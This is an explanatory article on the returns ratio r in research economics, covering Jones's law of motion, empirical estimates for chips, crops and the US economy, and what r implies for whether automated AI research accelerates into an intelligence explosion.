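# How the returns ratio r decides whether growth accelerates, and why limits turn acceleration into an s-curve

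## Growth rates, doubling times and feedback loops

The returns ratio, r, is the number of times a technology's performance doubles when the total research effort ever spent on it doubles. It matters most when a technology can do the research that improves it, because in the simplest models r then determines whether progress keeps speeding up or gradually slows down. Economists have studied returns of this kind for crop yields, computer hardware and whole economies. More recently, researchers have applied the ratio to AI, because AI systems now do part of the work of building better ones.

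### Steady growth and accelerating growth

Two quantities both start at 1. The first doubles every year. The second also doubles in its first year, but its next doubling takes six months and the one after that takes three months. The table gives the height of each curve on two kinds of graph. On an ordinary axis, equal heights represent equal amounts, so the step from 1 to 2 is as tall as the step from 7 to 8. On a logarithmic axis, multiplying by the same factor always adds the same height, so the step from 1 to 2 is as tall as the step from 4 to 8, and a curve's height shows how many times the quantity has doubled.

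| Month | Steady quantity, ordinary axis | Steady quantity, logarithmic axis | Accelerating quantity, ordinary axis | Accelerating quantity, logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 12 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 18 | 2.8 | 1.5 | 4 | 2 |
| 21 | 3.4 | 1.75 | 8 | 3 |

On ordinary axes, growth at a constant percentage rate and accelerating growth both curve upward, and they are hard to tell apart over a short stretch. On a logarithmic axis, growth at a constant rate is a straight line, while accelerating growth still curves upward.

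The slope on the logarithmic graph reflects the growth rate, which is the proportional change per unit of time. The steady quantity grows by about 6 percent a month throughout. The other grows by 6 percent a month for a year, then by 12 percent, then by 26. A growth rate can also be expressed as a doubling time, which shortens as the rate rises. The acceleration that matters for r is a rise in the growth rate, so that each doubling takes less time than the last.

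That is a stricter standard than the everyday one. The steady quantity has a constant growth rate, though many people would call its growth accelerating because it gains 1 in its first year, 2 in its second and 4 in its third. Gains can even rise while the growth rate falls. A quantity that goes from 1 to 4, 9, 16 and 25 in successive years gains more each year, but its annual growth rate drops from 300 percent to 125, then 78, then 56. Growth is slower than exponential when its rate falls, as in this example, exponential when the rate is constant, and faster than exponential when the rate rises.

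Research can speed up without changing the shape of the growth curve. The philosopher Toby Ord gives an example in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). If AI made research run ten times as fast as humans alone could manage, every year would bring a decade's worth of progress. The growth rate would jump once and then behave as before.

Some faster-than-exponential growth formulas reach infinity at a finite date. If the second quantity's doubling times kept halving, they would add up to 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 and so on, which never exceeds 24 months, so the formula reaches infinity at month 24. Growth of this sort is called singular. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real process to follow such a formula all the way. The formula describes only a stretch of the path, and something else takes over before that date. Other accelerating growth stays finite at every date. Ord imagines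 an AI measure that grows by 10 percent one month, 20 the next, then 30, and so on. On the smooth formula that fits this pattern, the first doubling takes about 3.7 months, the second 1.5, the third 1.2 and the tenth 0.6. The doublings keep getting shorter, but so gradually that their total has no limit.

Growth rates also depend on what one measures, so "AI is improving exponentially" means little unless the speaker names the quantity. For example, people sometimes say that chess programs have improved only linearly, by a roughly constant number of Elo points a year. An Elo rating is the logarithm of a measure of playing strength, defined so that the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds of one beating the other. Ord notes that the same history is exponential when measured by strength itself.

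### Open and closed loops

Research turns an input into an output. The input is research effort; the output is the level of the technology that the effort improves.

Suppose a battery maker's parent company sets the laboratory's budget according to the parent's own finances, so better batteries don't change the next year's budget. This is an open loop. The batteries may still improve exponentially if the parent raises the budget fast enough, but that growth is driven by the parent's funding rather than by earlier improvements in the batteries.

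An AI system that works on its own successor can create a feedback loop. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research group Forethought, describes the pure case, in which AI systems do all the research on AI software and the stock of computers stays fixed. When the software becomes more efficient, the same computers can run more AI researchers, who improve the software further.

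Real cases often fall somewhere between the two, and it is easy to see a closed loop where there is hardly any loop. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a test in a 2008 essay, *Sustained Strong Recursion*. In his example, a man on a salary of $100,000 buys one bond, spends the $500 it pays him each year and wrongly believes he is earning compound interest. His income has risen to $100,500 a year and will stay there. The test is to give him an unexpected $10,000 and watch his later income. If he habitually invests half of any money he finds, his earning power rises and there is a real feedback loop. The windfall makes no lasting difference if he buys a fixed $100 of bonds a year whatever happens.

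Yudkowsky applied the same test to chip-making, where engineers at Intel use computers to design computers. He guessed that if the engineers had been given computers from ten years in the future, in sealed boxes so that no knowledge leaked out, the doubling time of computing power would have fallen from 18 months to perhaps 17. He was guessing as an outsider, and a commenter objected that modern chips need modern computers to simulate them. Either way, the effect would be much larger if the engineers were themselves programs running on the chips. Chips six doublings better would then make them work 64 times as fast.

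By this standard the loop in AI research is partly closed. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that it was handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems, but that no system could yet design and develop its own successor unaided. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic merged came from its own model, Claude, and that its engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. This does not necessarily mean that research is eight times as fast, because code is only one input to research and more of it may not produce proportionally better models.

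### More researchers against harder problems

A closed feedback loop can produce growth without making it accelerate, as Yudkowsky's example of a bond buyer shows. If he puts $100,000 into bonds at 5 percent and reinvests four-fifths of the interest, his holdings grow by 4 percent a year as long as he continues. The growth is exactly exponential because the last dollar he invests earns the same 5 percent as the first.

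Research usually gets harder over time because people find the easy improvements first. In a closed loop, this rising difficulty slows progress while the growing workforce speeds it up. A toy model from Forethought shows both effects round by round. It starts with one AI researcher, which runs on a fixed stock of computers and writes one paper a month. Papers are the only form of progress, and their only effect is to make the software more efficient, so that more copies of the same researcher fit on the same computers. The first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, and therefore two months, after which there are two researchers.

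Suppose the second doubling needs six papers, which two researchers write in three months. If the third doubling needs eighteen papers, the four researchers then at work take four and a half months. Progress slows down because the number of papers needed triples each round while the workforce only doubles.

Suppose instead that the second doubling needs only three papers, which two researchers finish in a month and a half. The third doubling needs half as much work again, or four and a half papers, and four researchers finish them in a little over a month. Research still gets harder with each doubling, but the workforce grows faster than the difficulty, so each doubling arrives sooner than the last. If nothing else intervened, the workforce in the model would become infinite eight months after the start.

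Growth accelerates when the returns ratio r is above 1, meaning that each round of improvement adds enough research capacity to complete the next, harder round in less time. The toy model leaves out a lot, including any improvement in the researchers' ability and their need for computers to run experiments. But every serious version of the argument includes diminishing returns and a growing workforce, and disagreements about an AI takeoff are often about which of the two has the larger effect.

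### From Good's argument to a measurable ratio

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, described the closed loop long before anyone could build one. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than humans could, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".

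Good argues well that the feedback loop closes, but he gives no quantities, and his conclusion depends on them. Suppose the second machine in a line is 10 percent better than the first, the third 5 percent better than the second, and the fourth 2.5 percent better than the third, with the gains continuing to halve. Each machine designs a better successor, as Good described, but the line never gets more than about a fifth better than the first machine.

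Ray Solomonoff, another early AI researcher, put numbers on this idea in 1985. As Ord recounts it, Solomonoff supposed that AI takes over the work of making computers faster. Each doubling of computer speed then doubles the speed of the researchers and halves the time to the next doubling. The doublings take two years, one year, half a year and so on, so computer speed reaches infinity by the end of the fourth year. This is the accelerating quantity from the table on a longer timescale. The result depends on each doubling needing the same amount of research as the last, but chip-making has needed more and more labour and capital to keep its pace.

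In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) ran a similar calculation with doublings of 18, 9 and 4.5 months, but did not trust it as a forecast and asked what one would need to know to make a better one. Yudkowsky called the missing quantity "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more thinking power a system gains by using what it has to improve itself. Three cases illustrated the range. In a "fizzle", each step needs exponentially more work, and self-improvement soon peters out. In a "combustion", AI grows as the world economy has, compounding at a roughly steady rate and gradually shifting to a higher one. In an "explosion", the system reinvests its gains so quickly and with such high returns that its growth far exceeds human rates.

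Yudkowsky introduced these cases with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in 1942. Its behaviour depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. At k = 1.0006 the neutron count doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky warned against treating the comparison as an argument. It can also mislead readers about r, because k = 1 is the boundary between growth and decline, while r = 1 is the boundary between growth that speeds up and growth that slows down. A chain reaction with k fixed above 1, even at the 2.3 or so of a bomb, multiplies its neutrons by the same factor each generation, which is exponential growth with a very short doubling time.

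Yudkowsky's paper called for a theory more than it offered one, and its historical evidence supports different conclusions. Chess programs gained Elo points only steadily as their computing power grew exponentially, which supports the fizzle. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step before it, which Yudkowsky counted as evidence for the explosion. Intel spent exponentially growing amounts of money and researcher-hours on its chips, and computing power doubled faster than that investment did. Comparing those two growth rates gives a rough estimate of the returns, a method close to the later approach.

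Economists had already formalised that comparison to study why ideas get harder to find, and in 2024 the research group Epoch AI applied it to AI software. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* summarises the work and borrows the researcher Ajeya Cotra's nicknames for the two outcomes. The outcome is "foom" if a proportional improvement in AI software leads to a more than proportional improvement in the research that follows, and "fizzle" if the improvement in research is less than proportional. The formal version improves on Good and Yudkowsky because researchers can use it to estimate the ratio from records of past human research, before any feedback loop has closed.

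### What forecasts of AI gain from the answer

Extending a straight line on a logarithmic graph assumes that the growth rate will stay constant, which would be a coincidence in a closed loop. Forethought considers two other cases for the period after AI takes over all AI software research. In both, the first doubling takes one month. If each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last, five doublings take about 300 days. If each takes 63 percent as long as the last, five take about 74 days, and the sixth takes roughly three more. Even the slowing case improves the software about thirtyfold within a year, but it gives people months between doublings to test a system and respond to it, rather than the days they would soon have if doublings sped up.

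When the loop might close is a separate forecast from how fast AI would progress afterwards. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that an AI model fully trains its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60 percent, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported. Someone could accept that figure and still expect progress to slow afterwards. The follow-up to Forethought's study, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), gives a coincidentally similar probability, about 60 percent, that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one.

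Most proposals for governing AI target computer hardware, for instance by tracking large stocks of chips or by requiring safety tests for any system trained with more than a set amount of computing power. If software progress can keep accelerating on a fixed stock of computers, training a dangerous system could take less and less computing power, and a threshold that covers every such system one spring could miss most of them by autumn.

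## What r measures and where it comes from

Economists arrived at r while trying to explain why growth had not sped up. Paul Romer's 1990 growth model, and many models that followed it, made an economy's growth rate proportional to its number of researchers, so doubling the researchers would double the growth rate. In the United States, the number of researchers rose many times over during the twentieth century, but the growth rate stayed roughly the same. *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones, 1995) argued that the prediction did not fit the record of industrialised economies and proposed a modified equation in which research can get harder as technology advances.

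### Jones's law of motion

Economists call the equation a law of motion because it gives the speed at which technology improves at any moment:

dA/dt = δR^λ A^(1−β)

A is the output, such as the number of transistors on a chip or the yield of an acre of corn. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is how much A rises per unit of time. R is the input, the research effort at that moment, and is unrelated to the lowercase r. The constant δ reflects how productive researchers are in general and makes the units match.

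The duplication parameter, λ, measures how much research speeds up when more people work at once. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. λ is below 1 when researchers repeat each other's work or get in each other's way, which economists call "stepping on toes". At λ = 0.75, doubling the number of researchers speeds up research by only 68 percent.

The difficulty parameter, β, is easier to understand after dividing both sides by A, which turns the left-hand side into a growth rate:

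(dA/dt)/A = δR^λ A^(−β)

When β is zero, A disappears from the right-hand side, and the growth rate depends only on the number of researchers, as in Romer's model. When β is above zero, each doubling of A divides a fixed team's growth rate by 2^β. At β = 1, each doubling halves the growth rate, so the team adds the same absolute amount every year. When β is between 0 and 1, the team's yearly gains grow in absolute terms but shrink as a percentage, so research in a field can look as if it is getting easier when, measured by growth rates, it is getting harder.

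### From the law of motion to r

Suppose research effort grows at a steady rate. Output can also grow at a steady rate, but only if the right-hand side of the second equation stays constant, so the extra effort has to offset the extra difficulty exactly. R^λ grows at λ times the growth rate of research effort, and A^β grows at β times the growth rate of output. Setting the two equal gives

growth rate of output / growth rate of input = λ/β = r

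The growth rate of output tends towards r times the growth rate of input. If output grows faster than that, difficulty rises faster than the added effort can offset, and growth slows. If output grows more slowly, the added effort more than offsets the rise in difficulty, and growth speeds up.

It follows, as Jones found, that if a country doubles its researchers once and then lets their number grow at the old rate, its technology improves faster for a while before returning to its old growth rate. The technology ends up 2^r times as advanced as it would otherwise have been. Permanently faster growth would require the research workforce to keep growing faster than before, and a human workforce cannot outgrow the population forever.

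The definition of r in terms of cumulative input comes from the same equation. If effort has grown exponentially for a long time, the total effort ever spent grows at the same rate as current effort, so output doubles r times whenever the total doubles. With λ = 1, something stronger is true. Multiplying both sides of Jones's equation by A^(β−1) gives

A^(β−1) dA/dt = δR

The left-hand side is the rate at which A^β/β rises, and the right-hand side is δ times the rate at which research effort accumulates. If we sum both sides over time and ignore a small starting value, we find that A^β is proportional to cumulative input. Output is therefore proportional to cumulative input raised to the power 1/β, which is r when λ is 1. This holds whether the effort came quickly or slowly.

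| r | β (with λ = 1) | Output after cumulative input doubles | Output after cumulative input rises eightfold | Research needed for each doubling of output, compared with the doubling before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.4 times | 2.8 times | 4 times as much |
| 1 | 1 | 2 times | 8 times | 2 times as much |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 times | 64 times | 1.4 times as much |

The last column relates r to Forethought's toy model of AI researchers writing papers. In that model, r is 0.63 if the number of papers needed triples with each doubling of efficiency, and 1.7 if it rises by half.

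When λ is below 1, the timing of research matters as well as the total. If λ = 0.5, 25 researchers working for four years raise A^β by twice as much as 100 researchers working for one year. Both teams put in 100 researcher-years, but members of the smaller team duplicate less of each other's work. Reading r as "doublings of output per doubling of cumulative input" is therefore exact only when effort grows steadily. For a team of constant size, the exponent is 1/β rather than λ/β, so its progress looks somewhat better than r implies.

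### Chips, crops, medicine and the whole economy

The best-known measurements come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They defined research productivity as the growth rate of output divided by the number of researchers. If Romer's assumption held, research productivity would stay constant.

Bloom, Jones and colleagues divided research spending by the average earnings of college-educated men to estimate how many researchers the money could have hired, as they explained in an earlier version of the study (2017). They could not simply count researchers, because laboratories also buy equipment and firms hire people of differing ability. Less able recruits earn less and so count for less, which was one reason they thought it reasonable to set λ at 1.

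For computer chips, output was the number of transistors on a chip. By Moore's law this doubles about every two years, a continuously compounded growth rate of 35 percent a year. The research figures covered 30 semiconductor firms and 11 chip equipment makers. Between 1971 and 2014 their research effort rose 18-fold while the growth rate of transistor counts held roughly steady, so research productivity fell 18-fold, or 6.8 percent a year.

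Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. Research, measured by spending on breeding, bioengineering and crop protection, rose between threefold and more than 25-fold, depending on the crop and on which spending is counted. Research productivity for these crops fell by about 5 percent a year.

Medicine is harder to fit into the formula. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, counted the new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved each year. Research effort rose ninefold from 1970 to 2014. The number of new drugs per unit of effort had fallen elevenfold by 2007, then partly recovered, leaving a fivefold fall over the whole period. For particular diseases, as the OECD describes, they compared the number of scientific articles or clinical trials with the years of life saved, and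 again found that the same effort produced less over time. These results show falling productivity but don't give a value of r, because neither a year's count of new drugs nor the years of life saved is the level of a technology.

For the whole American economy, Bloom and colleagues measured research output by total factor productivity, the part of economic output that growth in labour and capital does not explain. They found that research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, or 4.3 percent a year, while research productivity had fallen 41-fold, or 5.1 percent a year. Research productivity also fell in the studies of chips and individual crops, which tested whether the economy-wide decline was an illusion created by new kinds of product. If an economy keeps inventing new kinds of product, the number of researchers per product may stay constant, and productivity may hold steady within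 each line of research while the total appears to fall.

Dividing the growth rate of output by the growth rate of research effort gives a quick estimate of r. The table's estimate for crops is based on yield growth of 1.5 percent a year, from NBER's *Bang for the R&D Buck Is in a Long, Steady Decline*, and on the assumption that research effort grew as fast as research productivity fell. The figures for the whole economy cover 1948 to 2014 and come from *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), a survey of methods from Epoch AI.

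| Field | Output | Growth of output per year | Growth of research effort per year | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | Transistors per chip | 35% | 6.8% | about 5 |
| Four crops | Yield per acre | 1.5% | about 5% | about 0.3 |
| Whole US economy | Total factor productivity | 1.4% | 5.2% | about 0.3 |

Research effort grew at similar rates in all three rows, but r is more than ten times as high for chips as for the others. Returns were high for chips even though Moore's law needs 18 times as many researchers as it once did, because that increase was spread over about 21 doublings of transistor counts. Each doubling required only about 15 percent more researchers to keep up the pace, whereas a single doubling of crop yields took several times as much research as before.

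The estimate of r for the whole economy hardly changes if researchers duplicate each other's work. With λ = 1, Bloom and colleagues' data give a β of about 3.1 and an r of 0.32. If λ is 0.75, a case they also considered, the 4.3 percent annual growth in research effort becomes only 3.2 percent growth in R^0.75. Progress per unit of R^0.75 fell by 4.0 percent a year rather than 5.1, which lowers β in proportion to about 2.4 and gives an r of 0.75/2.4, or about 0.31. Lowering λ makes research look less effective at any moment, but it also means that less of the slowdown is due to rising difficulty, so the two changes nearly cancel in the ratio. At r = 0.31, doubling the economy's productivity takes about nine times as much cumulative research.

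Tom Davidson, a co-author of Forethought's studies, had earlier estimated r for computer hardware at about 5 to 7, which means that doubling cumulative research improves hardware between 32-fold and 128-fold. The choice of which firms to count can alone shift r by about as much as the gap between 5 and 7. In Bloom and colleagues' narrowest count of relevant research across the industry, effort grew by 4.8 percent a year, which gives an r of about 7. In their broadest count, it grew by 7.6 percent a year, which gives 4.6. Counting Intel alone would lower r to 2.6, but Intel did only 0.4 percent of the industry's research in 1971, so its research growth mostly reflects a small firm becoming a large one.

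The estimate for the whole economy has a deeper problem. Erdil and colleagues fitted Jones's equation to 67 years of American data, but productivity and the number of researchers had risen together so smoothly that the data held about as much information on λ and β separately as three independent observations would. The ratio was easier to estimate, at about 0.25 with a standard error of 0.06, provided that λ is above zero. But the data could not rule out a λ of exactly zero, which would mean that extra researchers have no effect on productivity.

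This is more likely because research spending in the United States is a poor measure of the research that raises American productivity, some of which happens abroad, than because research is useless. Bloom and colleagues dropped several cases for a similar reason. They left out the falling price of light, for example, because they did not know how to add up the research behind generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, which all contributed to it. An r of about 0.3 is therefore a reasonable estimate for someone who already believes that research drives productivity, but the data are only weak evidence that it does. The quick method of dividing growth rates can be badly wrong, but not by enough to explain the gap between 0.3 and 5. For one chess program, it gave an r of 2.4, while Erdil and colleagues' fuller model gave 0.8.

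### Three quantities that resemble r

A bakery has economies of scale if doubling its ovens, flour and staff more than doubles its bread. It can have them without doing any research or improving its recipes. The closest equivalent in Jones's equation is λ, which describes what happens when research effort doubles all at once. Some economists have considered a λ above 1, which would mean that researchers help each other more than they get in each other's way. But r can be high even when λ is low. If λ were 0.75 and β were 0.15 for chips, large research teams would be wasteful and r would still be 5.

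An experience curve relates the cost of a product to the number of units ever made. If the cost of a solar panel falls by 20 percent each time cumulative production doubles, the number of panels per dollar doubles 0.32 times for each doubling of production, and 0.32 is the curve's exponent. The formula for this exponent is the same as the one for r with λ = 1, except that it uses cumulative production instead of cumulative research. If production doubles four times while cumulative research doubles once, r is 1.3, so mistaking the exponent for r would wrongly put the technology below 1.

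The third quantity is also called r. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord starts from the equation dA/dt = kA^r, in which r is simply the power of A that sets the speed of progress. To connect it with Jones's equation, Ord takes a closed loop with a fixed stock of computers, where A is the number of AI researchers each computer can run. Research effort is then proportional to A, so R^λ becomes a constant times A^λ, and Jones's equation turns into

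dA/dt = kA^(1+λ−β)

Ord's r is therefore 1 + λ − β. Ord's r and λ/β are both above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, so either one can be used to tell whether growth accelerates. They are equal when λ equals β, but can otherwise differ widely. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, λ/β is 2 and Ord's r is 1.5. With the whole-economy values of λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, λ/β is 0.31 and Ord's r is −0.65.

Ord's exponent gives the strength of the acceleration as well as its direction. Halving both parameters, to λ = 0.5 and β = 0.25, leaves λ/β at 2 but lowers Ord's exponent to 1.25. The growth rate then rises by only 19 percent each time output doubles, compared with 41 percent at the original values. Researchers can estimate λ/β, however, from historical growth rates even when those rates contain almost no information about λ and β separately, as in the American data. From here on, r means λ/β.

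### What counts as a doubling of output

Estimating r means counting doublings, so output has to be something that can meaningfully double. Efficiency fits fairly well, because researchers can count how many copies of an AI system one computer runs. They still have to do some averaging, since a new algorithm may save more computing on large problems than on small ones, as Erdil and colleagues point out. Capability is much harder to count, because nobody knows what it would mean for one system to be exactly twice as intelligent as another.

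In Ord's chess example, the same progress is linear in Elo points and exponential in playing strength. This is a serious problem for calculating r, because the same program and the same research give different values of r on different scales. Suppose a chess program climbs from 2,000 to 3,000 Elo points while cumulative research on it rises eightfold, which is three doublings. Measured in points, output has risen by half, or 0.58 of a doubling, so r is about 0.2. Measured by strength, which doubles every 120 points, output has doubled about eight times, and r is 2.8. Erdil and colleagues used a third scale for the chess program Stockfish. They asked how much faster a computer would have to be to produce the same gain in rating, and counted every 99 points as one doubling of efficiency. On that scale, r is 3.4.

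Points are the easiest scale to reject because their zero is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 to every player's rating would change r without changing the result of any game. More generally, Erdil and colleagues suggest choosing a scale on which exponentially growing research eventually produces exponentially growing output. But many scales meet this condition. If strength grows exponentially, so does its square, which doubles twice as often and therefore has twice the r.

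Economists have the same trouble outside AI. Bloom and colleagues chose their units so that a constant flow of ideas produces exponential growth, and conceded that a more accurate title might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" *Should-Read*, a note on the website of the think tank Equitable Growth, questioned why exponential growth should be the benchmark. Bloom and colleagues' results for individual companies also depend on the measure of output. With λ = 1, the figures in their appendix imply an r of about 1.0 if output is measured by sales, 1.2 by stock-market value and 0.6 by number of employees. The choice of measure may also explain part of the gap between chips and the whole economy, because a chip with twice as many transistors is not necessarily twice as useful. Using the appendix's figures for the semiconductor industry's total factor productivity instead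 of transistor counts lowers r from about 5 to about 3.

Some conclusions still hold after a change of scale. Ord shows that if a quantity reaches infinity at a finite date, its logarithm does too, so growth that is singular on one of these scales is also singular on the other. Acceleration does not always carry over, because a quantity can grow faster than exponentially while its logarithm does not. Some changes of scale also remove the infinity. In another of Ord's examples, the average time between an AI system's mistakes rises towards infinity, while the share of tasks it gets right only reaches 100 percent.

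To address this problem, Forethought's researchers measure AI systems by how much research they can do, since that is what matters in a closed loop. In Forethought's first study, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson count a capability improvement as one doubling if it raises the AI's total cognitive output as much as a doubling of efficiency would. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Tom Houlden count software as having doubled if an improvement speeds up AI progress as much as running twice as many copies in parallel. Researchers can then no longer square the scale or take its logarithm, because a doubling of output has to be worth a doubling of the research workforce.

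It is then difficult to find the exchange rate between better models and more copies. Suppose a new method halves the computing power needed to train a model of a given quality, and developers use the saving to train a better model on the same computers. Davidson and Houlden ask how many doublings in the number of copies would be as useful as that improvement. Small machine-learning experiments suggested about 1.7, and studies of differences in human workers' productivity suggested about 2.5. They settled on 2, which doubled their estimate of r for AI software at that step. They call such assumptions speculative.

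The conversion assumes that some number of extra copies would be as useful as the better model. That is plausible for routine programming, but less so for a problem that needs one hard insight, where a thousand mediocre researchers may get no further than ten. The conversion also assumes that the exchange rate stays about the same as AI improves, although the evidence comes from small models and from differences among humans. The rate applies only to AI research, so an improvement worth two doublings there might be worth much less in running a hospital.

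Duplicated work among the copies also affects the count of doublings. If λ is 0.75, doubling the speed of research takes about 2.5 times as many copies, so a capability improvement that makes research twice as fast counts as 1.3 doublings of output. A lower λ means more duplication, and the same improvement then counts as more doublings, so an error in λ also distorts the measure of output.

Leaving capability out would avoid the conversion but would describe a different process. Ord says that a model whose only output is efficiency describes a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion, because the AI researchers in it become more numerous but not more intelligent. Ord treats such a model as something like a lower bound, because AI systems that could improve both efficiency and intelligence would presumably work on both.

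## Why r = 1 is the dividing line in a closed loop

In Forethought's toy model of AI researchers writing papers, each doubling of efficiency doubles the workforce, so progress slows down only if the number of papers needed for the next doubling more than doubles. When that number rises by only half, each doubling takes 1.5/2, or 75 percent, as long as the last, and the eight-month limit is the sum of a geometric series:

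2 + 1.5 + 1.125 + … = 2/(1 − 0.75) = 8 months

If the number of papers exactly doubled, from 2 to 4 to 8, every doubling would take two months.

### From the toy model to a general rule

The toy model assumes that researchers never duplicate each other's work and that new ones arrive only at the end of a round. Jones's law of motion needs neither assumption. In a closed loop with a fixed stock of computers, research effort is proportional to A, the number of AI researchers that each computer can run. Writing it as R = cA, where c stands for the stock of computers, gives a growth rate of

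(dA/dt)/A = δ(cA)^λ A^(−β) = δc^λ A^(λ−β)

The growing workforce pushes the growth rate up through A^λ, and rising difficulty pushes it down through A^(−β). The growth rate therefore rises with A if λ is larger than β, that is, if r = λ/β is above 1. Epoch AI derives the condition this way. The stock of computers, c, and the general productivity of researchers, δ, affect how fast progress is at the start but not whether it speeds up.

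Each time A doubles, the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long. Replacing β with λ/r gives

length of a doubling ÷ length of the one before = 2^(λ(1/r − 1))

With λ = 1, this is 2^(1/r), the factor by which the research needed for a doubling increases, divided by 2, the factor by which the workforce increases, as in the toy model. An r of 0.7 gives a ratio of 2^0.43, or 1.35, and an r of 3 gives 2^(−0.67), or 0.63, which are the slowing and accelerating cases that Forethought considered. If the first doubling takes one month, the doublings at r = 3 add up to 1/(1 − 0.63), or 2.7 months, which is about 82 days. By the formula, every doubling after the fifth happens in the last eight days.

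The table shows how the outcome changes with r when λ is 1 and the first doubling takes a month. Ten doublings amount to roughly a thousandfold improvement.

| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings | Time for all doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 85 years | no limit |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 4.5 years | no limit |
| 0.9 | 1.08 times | 14.5 months | no limit |
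| 1 | the same | 10 months | no limit |
| 1.1 | 0.94 times | 7.7 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 0.79 times | 4.4 months | 4.8 months |
| 3 | 0.63 times | 2.68 months | 2.70 months |
| infinite | 0.5 times | just under 2 months | 2 months |

An infinite r means that research never gets harder, as in Solomonoff's calculation, where growth reached infinity after four years. With an r of 5, roughly the historical value for chips, it would reach infinity after 4.7 years. The rise in difficulty that economists have measured in chip research would therefore have made little difference to Solomonoff's result, although the calculation still assumes that AI does all the work and that building factories takes no extra time. Whether r is 3 or 6 generally matters much less than whether it is 0.7 or 1.3.

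Duplicated work doesn't move the dividing line, but it makes growth on both sides of it less extreme. If λ is 0.5, each doubling at r = 0.7 takes only 16 percent longer than the last. At r = 3, each doubling takes 79 percent as long as the last, and all the doublings together take 4.8 months.

### Power-law, exponential and singular growth

In the model, progress never stops when r is below 1, although researchers call this outcome a "fizzle". If r is also constant, output eventually grows as a power of elapsed time, with exponent r/(λ(1 − r)). With λ = 1 and r = 0.5, the exponent is 1, so output gains the same absolute amount every month. At r = 0.7, the exponent is about 2.3 and the monthly gains keep growing. At r = 0.3, about the value for crops and for the whole American economy, the exponent is 0.43 and the gains keep shrinking.

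Even if r stays fixed below 1, output eventually passes any given level. Its growth rate falls in inverse proportion to the time elapsed, so at r = 0.7 each doubling eventually takes about 35 percent as long as the whole process has taken so far. For output to level off, r has to fall towards zero, as it does near a ceiling.

At r = 1, A drops out of the equation and the growth rate stays at δc^λ. Growth is then exponential, and the stock of computers has a permanent effect on its rate.

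When r is above 1, output grows toward infinity at a finite date T. Output at time t is proportional to 1/(T − t) raised to the power r/(λ(r − 1)). At r = 3 and λ = 1, that power is 1.5, so output is multiplied by about 2.8 each time the remaining time halves.

### Whether r could be exactly 1

Exponential growth in a closed loop requires λ and β to be exactly equal, and nobody has given a reason why they should be. Economists call this a knife-edge case, and Epoch AI sets it aside in a footnote. Eth and Davidson, in the Forethought study, agree that it looks very unlikely but suggest that people might keep growth exponential anyway. During the COVID pandemic, governments imposed restrictions when infections were high and dropped them when infections fell. Public reactions to AI might similarly create more barriers when progress seems too fast and fewer when it seems too slow. Governments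 might also aim for a constant growth rate. In either case, the underlying returns to research would not have to equal 1, because people would be adjusting the research effort from outside, and the loop would no longer be fully closed.

An r close to 1 is much more likely than an r of exactly 1, and for a long time the two would look nearly the same. As the table shows, a thousandfold improvement takes 14.5 months at r = 0.9, 10 months at r = 1 and 7.7 months at r = 1.1. When r is 0.9 or 1.1, the doubling time changes by only 6 to 8 percent from one doubling to the next, which would be hard to detect with today's rough measures of AI progress. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord warns that tiny differences in the returns near r = 1 decide the long-run outcome, while the available measurements are noisy.

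Ord also questions whether the dividing line is as sharp as it looks. In Jones's equation, the speed of progress depends on a power of A, so any acceleration leads to a singularity, where output reaches infinity at a finite date. Other formulas don't have this property. Suppose A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution grows with the logarithm of A, because researchers benefit slightly from each other's work. The speed of progress is then proportional to A log(A), and the growth rate keeps rising without ever producing a singularity. Ord thinks this case is plausible but fragile, since a small amount of rising difficulty or duplicated work would be enough to disrupt it.

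### Partial feedback, and why chips improved steadily

So far, research effort has doubled whenever output doubled. Often it responds less strongly. The feedback strength, f, is the percentage by which research effort rises when output rises by 1 percent, so R is proportional to A^f. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λf−β), and it rises only if

rf > 1

The ratio between successive doubling times becomes 2^(λ(1/r − f)), so r has to be above 1/f for growth to accelerate. That threshold is 2 when f is 0.5 and 5 when f is 0.2.

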